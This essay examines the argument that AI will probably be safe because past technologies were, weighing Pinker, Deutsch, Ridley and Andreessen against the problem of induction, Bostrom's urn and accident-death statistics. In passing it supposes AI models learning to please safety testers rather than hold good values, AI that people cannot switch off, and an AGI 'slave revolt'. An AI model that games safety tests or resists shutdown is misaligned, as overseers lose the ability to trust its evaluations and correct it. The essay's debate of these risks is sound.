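# The Argument That AI Will Probably Be Safe Because Past Technologies Were

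## The argument from past technologies and the people who make it

Inductive optimism is the view that artificial intelligence (AI) will probably turn out well on balance because past powerful technologies did. Its advocates use it mainly to argue against people who warn that advanced AI could kill or subjugate humanity, such as Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The best-known optimists are the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, the Oxford physicist David Deutsch, the British science writer Matt Ridley and the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. They reach similar conclusions for quite different reasons.

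Written out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Over the past two centuries people have taken up many powerful technologies, among them steam power, electricity, cars, vaccines, nuclear fission and the internet.
2. Many contemporaries feared that one or another of these would bring disaster.
3. On balance these technologies made human life longer, richer and safer, and none of them produced a catastrophe from which civilisation could not recover.
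4. AI is a powerful technology of the same general kind.
5. Therefore AI will probably make life better and safer on balance, and will probably not produce such a catastrophe.

The first three premises are historical claims that readers can check, though people disagree over which harms to count. Premise 4 moves from past technologies to AI, and history alone cannot justify that step. Anyone who defends it has to explain how AI is like a steam engine, and why that similarity is the one that mattered.

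A technology can be "good on balance" by a wide margin and still carry a small chance of ruin. Falling death rates are evidence that technology has done more good than harm so far, but they are much weaker evidence that no single technology will ever go irrecoverably wrong.

### Counting cases and knowing causes

Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones. Suppose a commuter's bus came on time on 48 of the last 50 mornings. Those mornings are the bus's track record, just as a technology's track record is the observed history of its harms and benefits. If she expects the bus on time tomorrow simply because it usually has been, she is using enumerative induction, which means counting past cases without asking why they turned out as they did. Her neighbour knows that the bus starts from a depot two stops away and that the timetable gives the driver ten spare minutes. He expects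 it on time because those causes still operate, which is mechanism-based induction. They make the same forecast on an ordinary morning, but if the company moves the depot across town, he revises his at once, while she revises hers only after a week of late buses.

The 50 mornings are the commuter's reference class, the group of past cases with which she compares the new one. The base rate is how often the outcome occurred in that class, here 48 times in 50, or 96%. The choice of class can determine the prediction. Suppose snow fell on only two of those mornings, the bus was late on both, and snow is forecast for tomorrow. The bus was on time on 96% of all mornings but on none of the snowy ones. The snowy mornings are more like tomorrow, but there are only two of them. Anyone who forecasts AI from earlier technologies must also choose between using all inventions, of which there are thousands,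 and using the handful that closely resemble AI.

### Von Neumann's hedged version

John von Neumann, a mathematician who worked on both the atomic bomb and the early computer, gave a hedged version of the argument in his 1955 essay "Can We Survive Technology?", which Nielsen (2024) quotes at length in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* Von Neumann's concrete worries were nuclear weapons and deliberate control of the climate. He thought the danger was intrinsic to technical power, because the techniques that create it are useful or closely related to useful ones, and nobody can separate the harmless techniques from the harmful ones. He added that earlier societies had absorbed technical change by spreading its effects over a larger area, which was no longer possible because the effects now reached the whole earth.

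He then reasoned by induction from the past. People had survived similar trials before, he wrote, and the most hopeful answer was that they appear to have "a congenital ability to come through", after "varying amounts of trouble".

Von Neumann's argument rests almost entirely on counting past successes. By crediting them to a "congenital ability", he labels them without explaining them, and his "varying amounts of trouble" could include two world wars. He had also just named something that helped people through earlier tests and was now gone. He made no forecast, and the only remedy he offered was a long run of small, correct decisions.

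Michael Nielsen, a scientist who once worked on AI and came to doubt that doing so was wise, thinks people have done surprisingly well at handling the problems that science and technology create. He would leave worrying about such problems to later generations if not for artificial superintelligence, meaning a system that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. He expects such a system to speed up the arrival of new problems, and perhaps to become a threat itself.

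### Pinker and the culture of safety

Pinker names the cause that von Neumann left unspecified. His reasoning relevant to AI is in a 2019 essay, *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, which argues that norms and institutions, far more than machines, determine what a technology does to people. He gives his more general view in *Enlightenment Now* (2018). A review of the book, *enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, quotes his claim that there is "no limit to the betterments we can attain" as long as people keep applying knowledge to human flourishing.

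He first tested this on surveillance. If better technology made repression easier, he reasoned, Western societies should have grown more repressive over the centuries, and the most technically advanced countries should be the least free. He found the opposite in both comparisons. Governments jailed and guillotined Enlightenment thinkers when people still wrote with quills, and the most technically advanced countries now score highest on indexes of democracy and human rights.

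Pinker then turned to physical danger. Around 1900, Western societies tolerated very high numbers of accidental deaths at work, at home and in transport. As people came to value life more highly, governments and engineers used accident statistics to write regulations and change designs, and these death rates fell by more than 95% from their peaks. Pinker calls this the "culture of safety" and expects it to cover AI, which he describes as "like any other technology". He says engineers develop AI incrementally, design it to satisfy several conditions at once, test it before they use it, and keep adjusting it for efficacy and safety.

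Pinker backed premise 4 with a separate argument that AI has no special property that sets it apart from past technologies. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to find means to a goal, and that being smart is not the same as wanting something. In his view, people want to dominate their rivals because natural selection gave them that desire, and a machine need not have it. He also argued that intelligence alone can't solve every problem, since knowledge of the world comes from observation and experiment, which take time. His forecast depends on this argument as much as on the accident statistics. If a machine might acquire goals that nobody intended and act on them faster than people can respond, a century of improvements to car brakes is weak evidence about whether AI will be safe.

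In the 2023 podcast *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, Joseph Walker asked both men about AI safety. Pinker answered that every AI researcher should be a safety researcher, just as a bicycle tyre maker does not have one set of engineers to make the tyre hold air and another to stop it blowing out. He also expected the real safety problems to become apparent as people built particular systems and saw the harms, many of which nobody could anticipate. That is a fair account of how cars and factories became safer, but the process works only if early accidents are small enough for people to survive and learn from.

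Pinker does not think every invention is good. When Walker asked him for a technology that people might reasonably halt, Pinker named gain-of-function research, in which scientists give a virus new or stronger abilities in order to study it. He also wondered whether history could have produced microchips and vaccines without weapons of mass destruction.

Steven Pinker's position on AI has since shifted. In March 2023 Marginal Revolution published his complaint, in *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023), that discussions of AI as an existential threat were "unmoored" from the history of technology and other fields. On 26 September 2026, in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) granted that the dangers of AI are real but argued that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. He was replying to Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who had challenged him to a public debate.

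According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter, Pinker still thinks that people exaggerate the risk of extinction. But he admitted that he had underestimated how capable language models would become and had not expected AI companies to release products so recklessly. The dangers he takes seriously are bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unconstrained AI agents. He recommends careful safety engineering, with independent oversight, accountability and human control.

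The admission about recklessness weakens the argument more than the one about capability. In 2019 the inference from cars to AI depended on engineers actually making sure that a technology is "tested before it is implemented". If the companies are reckless, the phrase now describes only what they ought to do. They may still come to adopt a culture of safety, as factory owners did, but that is a forecast about law and politics, and the accident rates that Pinker cites took decades to fall.

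Alexander, who puts the probability of human extinction from AI at 20% according to the same Chinese report, replied in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. He compared Pinker's forecasts, including doubts in 2019, 2022 and 2023 that language models would become much more capable, with the models that came later. The criticism is fair on capability, and Pinker had largely conceded it. It proves less about safety, because someone can misjudge how powerful AI will become and still be right that institutions will make it safe.

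The exchange continued in November, when Pinker (2026) discussed the difference between AI safety and AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Four days later, Shermer (2026) released a podcast episode with Pinker, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, which covers, among other topics, where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from.

### Deutsch on knowledge not yet created

Deutsch, who founded the field of quantum computing, argues from a principle and has little use for statistics. The principle, which Pinker used as the epigraph of *Enlightenment Now*, is that people can solve any problem given the right knowledge, unless the solution would violate the laws of nature. In the debate *Optimism, Knowledge, and the Future of Enlightenment* (Deutsch and Rees, 2015), Deutsch maintained that all problems stem from a lack of knowledge. Martin Rees, an astrophysicist, shared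 his optimism about technology but was pessimistic about politics. This disagreement matters because people in power may not act on the knowledge that would avert a disaster.

Deutsch also holds that nobody can tell in advance what kind of knowledge a problem will require. He told Walker that if someone had asked in 1900 how to produce as much electricity as people would want in 2000, nobody would have looked for the answer in the properties of the uranium atom. On this view, a forecast of doom tends to include the danger and leave out the remedies that people have yet to invent.

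The point is sound, but the forecaster of 1900 would have missed the atomic bomb as well. Nielsen recounts that Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry at the US naval academy, assured others as an expert in explosives that the bomb would never go off. Not knowing what people will discover should lower confidence in optimistic forecasts as much as in pessimistic ones. Deutsch seems to accept this. In *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he declined to prophesy about the coming centuries because he does not know most of the advances that people will make in them.

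Deutsch did appeal to the track record in that interview. Patel had objected that destroying costs less than building, and asked what happens when a new bomb costs $60,000. Deutsch replied that people have been getting safer throughout the history of civilisation. He said that plagues once killed a third or more of the population, and that an asteroid ten kilometres wide, which would have wiped out humanity at any earlier time, would now just mean higher taxes. This is a good answer about natural dangers, but Patel had asked about dangers that people make. On those, Deutsch said that nobody currently has the technology to end civilisation, even on purpose, and also that humanity could destroy itself if it made enough wrong choices.

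About AI he holds two views, depending on what the word covers. Present systems, he said in 2023, are "just a technology", and their safety is a question like that of driverless cars: society argues over a standard, perhaps a hundred times fewer deaths than human drivers cause, and engineers then meet it. No technology is completely safe, he added, and a steam locomotive killed a member of parliament on the first day that the public saw one. (He presumably meant William Huskisson, who died at the opening of the Liverpool and Manchester Railway in 1830. The public had seen steam locomotives well before that.)

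Deutsch uses "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) to mean a program with the full creative range of a human mind. He considers it "a wholly different type of technology, because AGIs will be people". In his view, forcing them to compute for their makers would be slavery, and the most plausible route to an AI catastrophe would be a slave revolt. He would raise them as members of society, and he guessed that people would avoid enslaving them.

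Premise 4 is therefore true of today's AI but false of AGI, according to Deutsch. Citing him for the view that AI is one more technology is incomplete without the exception for AGI. In 2023 he saw no sign that AGI was near. His test is creativity, and he denied that ChatGPT was creative even after it had written a poem that he put on his website, so it is hard to tell what a later system would have to do to change his mind.

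### Ridley and Andreessen on innovation

Ridley argues from economic history in *The Rational Optimist* (2010), crediting innovation and trade for the rise in living standards, which has been steepest over the past two centuries. Exchange lets people specialise, and both sides of a trade gain. On 16 September 2024 he restated the case to the historian Andrew Roberts at the Hoover Institution, saying that about half the world lived in extreme poverty when Ridley was born and about 9% do today.

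He worried less about AI than about bad policy, including too much regulation and a loss of confidence in the values that go with innovation. Some generative AI tools did "spook" him, because they make things up and later models learn from the fabrications, which could lead to runaway misinformation. He doubted this would happen but didn't rule it out: "I'm still an optimist but it's possible."

Two other remarks in the interview bear on Ridley's method. He volunteered that he had been too starry-eyed about social media. Early critics of the internet had predicted a generation of lonely people in basements, and when he saw that prediction fail, he concluded that people would come to understand one another's point of view. This was one mistake, and he admitted it, but he had relied on the failure of an earlier alarm, which is the kind of evidence inductive optimists use. He also called it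 almost certain that the virus behind Covid-19 came out of a laboratory in Wuhan, which scientists still dispute. If he is right, a research accident killed millions of people, and it belongs in the track record from which he argues.

Ridley and Pinker cite overlapping history but draw different lessons from it. Pinker credits regulation with part of the fall in accident deaths, while Ridley considers too much regulation one of the chief threats to further progress. Both could be right about different industries or decades. A mechanism-based forecast for AI still has to establish what made past technologies safer, because a government that took Ridley's advice too far could remove the regulation that, on Pinker's account, helped reduce deaths.

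Andreessen makes the most general version of the argument. In two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, he treated technology as the main source of growth and human welfare. He described fear of AI as the latest of many moral panics over inventions, and argued that slowing AI down would lead to deaths it could have prevented. The base rate looks excellent when the reference class is all of technology, but it is not very informative, because the plough, penicillin and nerve gas share little that is relevant to AI.

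### Three strengths of the claim

People who argue from past technologies assert claims of quite different strength, sometimes within a single article.

The boldest of these claims is that AI *will* be safe. Careful advocates avoid it, and Deutsch and Ridley both say that things could go badly. It appears mostly in headlines and newspaper commentary. In *No, AI bots won’t extinguish humanity on their own* (30 September 2026), a Los Angeles Times columnist wrote flatly that AI is not poised to extinguish humankind. The columnist relied on Michael Vermeer, a specialist in the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND. By the column's account, Vermeer and his colleagues were inclined to dismiss extinction threats but conceded that these "cannot be ruled out". No track record could establish that AI will be safe, because a single exception would refute the claim.

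The claim that AI will *probably* be safe is inductive optimism in the strict sense. It needs support from either a set of comparable technologies that mostly turned out safe or a mechanism that kept past technologies safe and can be shown to still operate. It also needs at least a rough probability, because "probably" is compatible with a 5% chance of catastrophe, and few people would board an aeroplane with that risk.

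The most modest claim is that the burden of proof lies with those who warn about AI. Chilson (2026), in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, called Yudkowsky and Soares's thesis an extraordinary claim that requires extraordinary evidence, and objected that they offer a chain of thought experiments instead. His headline makes the boldest claim, but this argument supports only the most modest one. Vermeer calls predictions of extinction "prophecies" because each involves critical assumptions that nobody can test. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complained that the people who accuse them of destroying the world have no standard argument to respond to. These complaints about the case for doom would have the same force if past technologies had turned out badly. A reader commenting in the newsletter of Human Progress, a project that publishes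 data on rising living standards, did tie the burden of proof to the record, arguing that humanity has survived by discovering knowledge faster than new threats emerged, so those who fear intelligence itself must make their case.

A good track record supports this modest claim better than the bolder ones, because a presumption only sets where the discussion starts. But Nielsen observes that if a person can describe a route to extinction in detail, finding it does not take superhuman intelligence, so demanding detailed scenarios excludes the very danger in dispute. Also, in some of the industries with the best records, makers already have to show that their products are safe. An aircraft manufacturer, for example, must satisfy a regulator that a new design is safe before an airline may carry passengers in it. If that rule helped produce the good record, the record is a poor reason to exempt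 AI from a similar one.

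## Three thought experiments about trusting a good record

Even the claim about the burden of proof assumes that a good past gives some reason to expect a good future. Philosophers call the question of what justifies this assumption the problem of induction, or Hume's problem, after the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume. Logic alone cannot justify it, because it is not contradictory to suppose that tomorrow will break every pattern people have noticed. Experience cannot justify it either. Someone who says that the future will resemble the past because it always has is already using the past to predict the future.

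No answer to the problem of induction has satisfied all philosophers. *How Not to Know the Principle of Induction*, a paper about Bertrand Russell's attempt, describes several others. Some philosophers hold that reasoning from experience is part of what it means to be reasonable. Some argue that using induction to justify induction is circular but harmless. Falsificationists, who follow Karl Popper, reject induction altogether. Everyone still learns from experience, as Hume did. Three stories, about a chicken, a turkey and an urn, help with the narrower question of when a good record deserves trust.

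### Russell's chicken

In *The Problems of Philosophy*, Russell (1912) describes a man who feeds a chicken every day of its life and then wrings its neck. After hundreds of feedings, the chicken infers that he will feed it again. It is wrong because he was feeding it in order to eat it, which it could not have learned from the feedings.

Russell meant to defend induction, though people sometimes retell his story as a refutation of it. In the chapter *On Induction*, he argued for the principle that the more often two things have occurred together without exception, the more probable it is that they will occur together next time. The probability can come as close to certainty as you like without reaching it. He thought that nobody could prove this principle from experience without circular reasoning, so people must either accept it on its own merits or give up every expectation, including that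 bread will feed them.

A failed expectation also doesn't disprove the principle, because a probability is always relative to some body of data. In Russell's example, a man who has seen many white swans concludes that all swans are probably white. His argument is sound, even though some swans are black. If he also learns that colour varies a great deal within many animal species, he should become less confident, but he did not misjudge the data he had before.

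By Russell's standard, a person who knows only that two centuries of inventions have mostly turned out well is right to expect the same of the next one. But people know more than that about AI. For instance, several companies are trying to build systems that outperform humans at nearly all intellectual work, which nobody attempted with the steam engine. This may turn out not to matter, but it is the same kind of information as the fact about animal colours, and an optimist has to take it into account.

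### Taleb's turkey

Nassim Nicholas Taleb replaced the chicken with a turkey in *The Black Swan* (2007), in the chapter *One Thousand and One Days, or How Not to Be a Sucker*. People feed the turkey for a thousand days, and with each feeding it grows surer that they have its interests at heart, until they kill it on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving. Taleb uses "black swan" for an event that lies outside normal expectations, has an extreme impact, and looks predictable once it has happened.

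Taleb added two points to Russell's story. First, the surprise depends on what one knows, since the butcher expected what happened that Wednesday. Second, the turkey is most confident when it is in the most danger, so its experience may have been worse than having none.

If the chance of disaster is the same every day, a longer run without one is stronger evidence that the chance is small. But the turkey's record misleads it, because the days that add to the record also fatten the turkey for slaughter. AI could be similar, because AI systems become more capable with each year that passes without a catastrophe.

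Some of Taleb's real examples fit the turkey story better than others. In the summer of 1982, he writes, large American banks lost close to everything they had ever earned, because the Latin American countries they had lent to defaulted together. This fits the story well, since the steady profits came from taking the risk that ruined the banks. He also quotes a 1907 boast, attributed to E. J. Smith, that the captain had never been in an accident worth speaking about. Smith was in command of the *Titanic* when it sank in 1912. His case fits less well, because his record was consistent with a small chance of disaster on every voyage, and his safe voyages did not raise that chance.

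Taleb (2008), in *The Fourth Quadrant*, gave the statistical reason why such records mislead. People observe events but never the probabilities behind them, and many different sets of probabilities could have produced the same events. These sets may have similar probabilities for ordinary days but completely different ones for the worst day. He estimated that finding the frequency of an event that happens about once in 1,000 days takes some 3,000 days of data, and that an event that happens once in 5,000 days takes 15,000 or more. No such data exist for very rare disasters, so a forecaster has to rely on a theory of what causes them.

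### Why the turkey objection needs a relevant difference

The turkey objection to inductive optimism is that a long run of good outcomes can end suddenly when its hidden cause changes. A turkey is fed every day until it is killed for Thanksgiving. In this analogy, people are the turkey, the inventions of the past two centuries are the feedings, and AI may be the change that ends the run of good outcomes.

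The strongest reply to the turkey objection is that if a good record is worthless merely because it could end, every other record is worthless too, including those that people who warn about AI rely on. They expect AI to keep improving because it has improved so far, and they expect competing companies to cut corners because such companies often have. Some also point to what happened when technologically stronger societies met weaker ones. Someone who believed that the past is no guide would have to say that AI might stop improving tomorrow or become benevolent for no reason, and would have no more reason to fear AI than to trust it.

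Over 1,001 days, a turkey that always expects breakfast is right 1,000 times, and one that always expects slaughter is right once. But the hopeful turkey's single mistake is fatal, so counting correct forecasts is a poor way to judge it.

Suppose that a family feeds a pet parrot every day until it dies of old age. For the first thousand days, a diary of the parrot's meals would look just like a diary of the turkey's. A reader could tell which bird was in danger only by learning something else, such as that one lives in a sitting room and the other on a farm that sells poultry in November. A person who raises the turkey objection against a particular forecast therefore has to name a relevant difference that makes the new case more like the farm. In practice, that means explaining what caused the good outcomes and why that cause may stop producing them.

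The farmer in the story wants a fat bird throughout, while the turkey's weight changes. One proposed equivalent for AI is that past technologies turned out well partly because people could notice a fault, switch the machine off and redesign it. If so, a system that people could not switch off would differ from them in a relevant way. Optimists can dispute this specific claim about causes with evidence, and accepting it does not require distrusting experience in general.

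Taleb would probably agree. He says he is not a sceptic in the philosophical sense and only wants to avoid "crossing the street blindfolded". He also thinks people can sometimes eliminate a Black Swan through science, which for the turkey would have meant finding out about Thanksgiving.

One of his arguments seems to work without a named difference. He writes that people don't need evidence that a gun is loaded to refuse a game of Russian roulette. They need evidence of safety before they play. This is good advice when an error would be ruinous, but it leaves open how likely the disaster is. It also requires some reason to put a thing in the same class as the gun. Without one, people following the same advice would have refused the first vaccines.

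### Deutsch against induction

Deutsch drew a much more radical conclusion from the chicken. In *The Fabric of Reality* he called inductivism "false, root and branch". Inductivism is the theory that scientists arrive at theories by generalising from repeated observations and then justify them with more observations. Deutsch thought the usual lesson of the story concedes too much to inductivists, because it assumes that the chicken could extrapolate from its feedings alone. He argued that it must already have had an explanation of the farmer's behaviour, perhaps that the farmer felt kindly towards chickens, and that its false prediction followed from this false explanation.

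He then supposed that the farmer starts bringing more food than usual. A chicken that believes the farmer is kind will conclude that it has even less to worry about, while a chicken that thinks he is fattening it up will conclude from the same evidence that slaughter is close.

An AI safety record can be ambiguous in the same way. Suppose each new model gives fewer harmful answers in its maker's safety tests than the one before. This is reassuring if training gives the models good values, but if training mainly teaches them what testers like to see, the better scores are only weak evidence of how the models will behave elsewhere.

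Deutsch's alternative comes from Popper. People start with a problem, guess at explanations, and then criticise the guesses, sometimes by experiment. Most guesses fail before anyone tests them. For example, people rightly reject the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures a cold, because nothing explains how it would work. In the book's opening chapter, *The Theory of Everything*, he imagined an oracle that can predict the result of any experiment but explains nothing. It could predict that a spaceship would explode on take-off, but engineers would still have to work out why. He told Walker, in *Against Bayesianism*, that he once held the common-sense view, which he found in Russell when he was young, that people expect the sun to rise because they have seen it rise every day.

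I think Deutsch is right that a record supports a forecast only with the help of some explanation, but his total rejection of induction is harder to accept. He says that justifying an explanation automatically justifies its predictions. But using today's best explanation to predict tomorrow still assumes that the world will keep working the same way, the assumption that worried Hume.

Deutsch's optimism rests on his principle that people can solve any problem, given the right knowledge, unless the laws of nature rule the solution out. If he rejects induction, he can't infer his optimism from a good record. In the magazine New York Moves, he derives the principle from the claim that the physical world can be explained. Keeping a powerful AI under control, for example, breaks no known law of physics, so there should be some knowledge that would let people do it.

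This argument does not establish when people will acquire the knowledge. Deutsch writes in the same text that people fail because they "did not know enough, in time", and a civilisation that would have found the answer a year too late is still destroyed. The argument also includes no odds. According to the Times Higher Education review of his later book *The Beginning of Infinity*, he separates prediction, which rests on present knowledge, from prophecy, which ignores the knowledge people have yet to create. By that standard, "AI will probably be safe" looks like a prophecy. When he told Patel that people have been getting safer throughout the history of civilisation, he could consistently offer this only as an illustration of his explanation that growing knowledge protects people.

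### Norton's local inductions and two ways to predict a sunrise

John Norton (2021), a philosopher of science, argues in *The Material Theory of Induction* that facts about a subject, rather than a general rule, determine which inductive inferences about it are good. His first example is Marie Curie, who inferred the crystal properties of radium chloride in general from the sample she had. In a simpler case, a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold can expect the same result from every other, because gold atoms are alike in the ways that affect melting point. A vet who weighs one dog learns little about the weight of other dogs. The two inferences have the same form, so only the facts about gold and dogs explain why the first is better.

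Norton's main argument is that for any inductive inference, one can describe a universe in which it would reliably fail. Whether our universe is suitable is a question of fact, and if it is, that fact justifies the inference. He sums this up in the slogan "All induction is local." He considers probability powerful in the right places, but he also thinks people who use it have to show, case by case, that the facts of the subject allow it.

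He treats analogies similarly. Philosophers have tried to say what form a good analogy takes, and he thinks they have failed because the rules required became too complex. He argues that for scientists, an analogy is a fact about two things. If so, an optimist who says that AI is like earlier technologies is making a factual claim, and needs to say which fact makes steam engines and AI systems alike in how dangerous they are. Calling them both technologies does not identify such a fact, since technologies differ from one another far more than two samples of gold do.

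One objection is that people learned the facts about gold by induction too, so each justification needs another. Norton left the overall structure of inductive support to another book. The problem matters less for the argument about AI than it might seem, because optimists and pessimists would face it equally.

Russell's sunrise example shows what background facts add. Suppose two people expect the sun to rise tomorrow. One has counted 10,000 sunrises without a failure and relies on enumerative induction. The other knows that the earth rotates and that nothing is about to stop it, and relies on mechanism-based induction. Russell pointed out that the second person has not escaped Hume's problem, because the only reason to believe the laws of motion will hold tomorrow is that they have held so far. But those laws have far more evidence behind them than 10,000 sunrises provide, because they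 are also confirmed by countless other events, such as the tides and the flight of a thrown ball.

The person who knows the mechanics can also say when the prediction will fail. She would change her forecast if astronomers found an approaching body large enough to stop the earth's rotation in a collision. She also knows that the sun does not rise in midwinter in Tromsø, in the far north of Norway. If both people flew there in December, the person who counts past sunrises would expect one the next morning and would keep being wrong for weeks.

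Russell made a related point about falling. "Unsupported bodies in air fall" is a good rule, but balloons and aeroplanes are exceptions. The laws of gravitation and motion have no such exceptions, and they explain both why stones fall and why balloons rise. "New technologies turn out well" is like the rule about falling, and nerve gas is one of its exceptions. A satisfactory account would explain both the successes and the exceptions, and show which group AI belongs to. Pinker attempts such an account with his culture of safety, so his version of the argument is better than one that only counts inventions.

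However, naming a mechanism behind a good record does not guarantee that the record will continue. Taleb's example is the economist Ben Bernanke, who in 2004 described a new era of economic stability and offered many explanations for it. A financial crisis followed within a few years. His explanations fit the calm years, but almost any explanation would have. A proposed mechanism deserves more trust if it also correctly predicts something outside the record that suggested it, as the laws of motion do.

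### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2019) compared human creativity to drawing balls from a giant urn. Each ball is a possible idea, discovery or invention, and people can't put a ball back once they have drawn it. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or a mixed blessing. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn a great many balls so far, mostly white, some grey and none black. This record doesn't show that the urn has no black balls, or too few to worry about, because we would also expect a clean run, for a while, from an urn with a few black balls in it.

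In September 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. These are very hard to produce, but nobody had arranged for them to be. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass had been enough. Any capable student could have destroyed a city, and governments would have had to police the possession of glass.

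Bostrom concludes from this that humanity has avoided a black ball because it has "just been lucky", not because of careful policy. The example supports luck in one sense, since Szilard could not have known what the physics would permit. But the clean record cannot show that there was ever a black ball to avoid. Bostrom also gives policy some credit, saying that treaties and efforts against proliferation are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. He thinks it is an open question whether black balls exist, but that it is unreasonable to be confident there are none.

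The urn lets us put a number on the uncertainty. The rule of three says that after *n* independent trials with no event, the 95% upper bound on the chance per trial is about 3/*n*, because with any higher chance, a run with no events would happen less than one time in twenty. One hundred harmless inventions therefore give an upper bound of about 3% on the chance that the next is a black ball, though the true chance may be zero. If it were 3%, the next hundred draws would include at least one black ball about 95% of the time.

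The answer depends almost entirely on what counts as one draw. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an Effective Altruism Forum essay replying to Bostrom, puts a reasonable upper bound on the ratio of black balls to white ones at about 1 in 500 million. Getting that bound from the rule of three would require about 1.5 billion harmless draws. The other counts in the table below are round numbers chosen for illustration.

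| What counts as a draw | Harmless draws | Upper bound on the chance per draw |
|---|---|---|
| Technologies powerful enough that they might have ended civilisation | 10 | about 26% |
| Major inventions | 100 | about 3% |
| Inventions of every size | 1 million | about 3 in a million |
| Nearly every new idea | 1.5 billion | about 1 in 500 million |

(The rule of three is only rough for ten draws, so the first row gives the exact figure.)

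Bostrom's definitions seem to favour a large count, because he uses "technology" in its broadest sense, which includes scientific ideas, institutional designs, ideologies and memes. But many inventions, such as a new bicycle bell, could never have ended civilisation, and their harmlessness is no evidence about the safety of an engineered virus. Adding a million bicycle bells to the record makes the bound look reassuring without making anyone safer. The first row is closer to the question people are asking about AI, but its bound is so loose that it hardly restricts anyone's opinion.

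A broad definition of technology also makes the record less clean. Bostrom says that the European inventions behind ocean travel and conquest could count as a black ball for the indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia. The only reason they are not an exception to his record is that those peoples did not invent them. According to the Forum essay, Mongol armies may have killed over a tenth of all the people then alive. For the hypothesis in his title, Bostrom counts as civilisational devastation the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a halving of world output that lasts more than a decade. If ways of organising an army are technologies, people have already drawn at least one very dark grey ball.

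The rule of three also requires that the draws be independent and that the urn stay the same. The Forum essay objects that real inventions affect one another. Cheap and effective vaccines would make an engineered virus less dangerous, so a ball that would be black today might be grey in twenty years. The essay therefore argues that faster progress can be safer. If every black ball has an antidote somewhere in the urn, drawing several balls at once raises the chance that the antidote arrives before or with the danger.

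That conclusion depends on every danger having an antidote, which the essay supports partly by assuming that a civilisation with all possible technologies would be stable. Inventions can also make one another more dangerous. For example, a recipe for a virus becomes a much greater threat once laboratories can order the DNA by post. The essay's view of the statistics is close to Bostrom's, though. It says that statistical analysis cannot determine whether the urn contains a black ball until someone draws one or the urn is empty.

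Norton's test applies to the urn as well. With a real urn, we know the facts that justify the arithmetic, namely that the number of balls is fixed and the person drawing cannot see their colours. Nobody has established anything like that for inventions. It is also unclear how many draws AI represents. If every new model is a draw, developers have already made a great many, and all have been harmless by Bostrom's standard. If AI is a single invention that people are still making, nobody has seen the colour of its ball yet.

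## Accident deaths in the twentieth century

The fall in accidental deaths is the best evidence inductive optimists have, and officials have counted these deaths for over a century. Pinker supports his claim of a culture of safety by citing a drop of more than 95%, and often 99%, from highs in the first half of the twentieth century.

According to Pinker's *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Americans became 99% less likely to die in a plane crash over the twentieth century, 96% less likely to die in a car accident and 95% less likely to die at work. The declines were 92% for fire, 90% for drowning and 88% for pedestrian deaths, but only 59% for falls.

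### Checking the numbers

The longest series covers American roads. In the Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026), the death rate fell 95%, from 24.08 per 100 million vehicle miles in 1921 to 1.19 in 2024. It fell 97% from its 1909 peak, though the mileage estimates for those early years are rough. At the 1921 rate, the miles driven in 2024 would have led to about 790,000 deaths instead of 39,254.

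The road death rate remains close to its lowest ever. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the 2025 rate at 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles traveled, the second lowest after 1.08 in 2014. The agency's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives an estimate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026. That is not yet a record, because the rate is usually lower in the first half of a year than in the second.

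Rise With Drew's *Is there good news about accidental deaths* includes a passage in which Pinker puts the chance of dying in a plane crash at under five in a million in 1970 and about a hundredth of that by 2015. The estimate is his own, but recent history is consistent with it. The collision of an airliner and an army helicopter near Washington in January 2025, which killed 67 people, was the first major crash of an American airliner in almost 16 years.

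Work has also become far safer. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Achievements in Public Health, 1900-1999* gives a rate of 61 deaths per 100,000 workers in 1913. The rate for 2024 was 3.3, or 95% lower, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Fatal work injuries down in 2024* (2026). The exact percentage is uncertain because officials changed how they counted. For example, in the Bureau's *Figure 5. Workplace fatalities per 100,000 workers, 1970–2013*, the rate drops from 9.0 in 1990 to 4.9 in 1995, but the data source changes between those years. The average also fell because fewer Americans now do dangerous jobs such as mining, though mining itself became about 13 times safer per worker over the century. In a single Pennsylvania county, 195 steelworkers died in the year from July 1906, compared with 17 in the whole country in 1997.

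Pinker's claim about domestic accidents is not true in general. According to the National Safety Council, an American non-profit organisation, the rate of preventable deaths at home was 25 per 100,000 people in 1928, 8.6 in 1990 and 31.7 in 2024. Even at its lowest, the rate had fallen by only about 65%, and it has since risen above the 1928 level, mostly because of drug overdoses and falls among older people.

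According to Shortform's book summary *Is the World Safe?*, Pinker acknowledges the rise in overdoses but argues that one exception does not cancel the overall trend. Falls are a second exception. Garnett, Hedegaard and Spencer found that the age-adjusted death rate from falls rose from 6.2 to 10.1 per 100,000 between 1979 and 2019, so the growing number of old people does not explain the rise.

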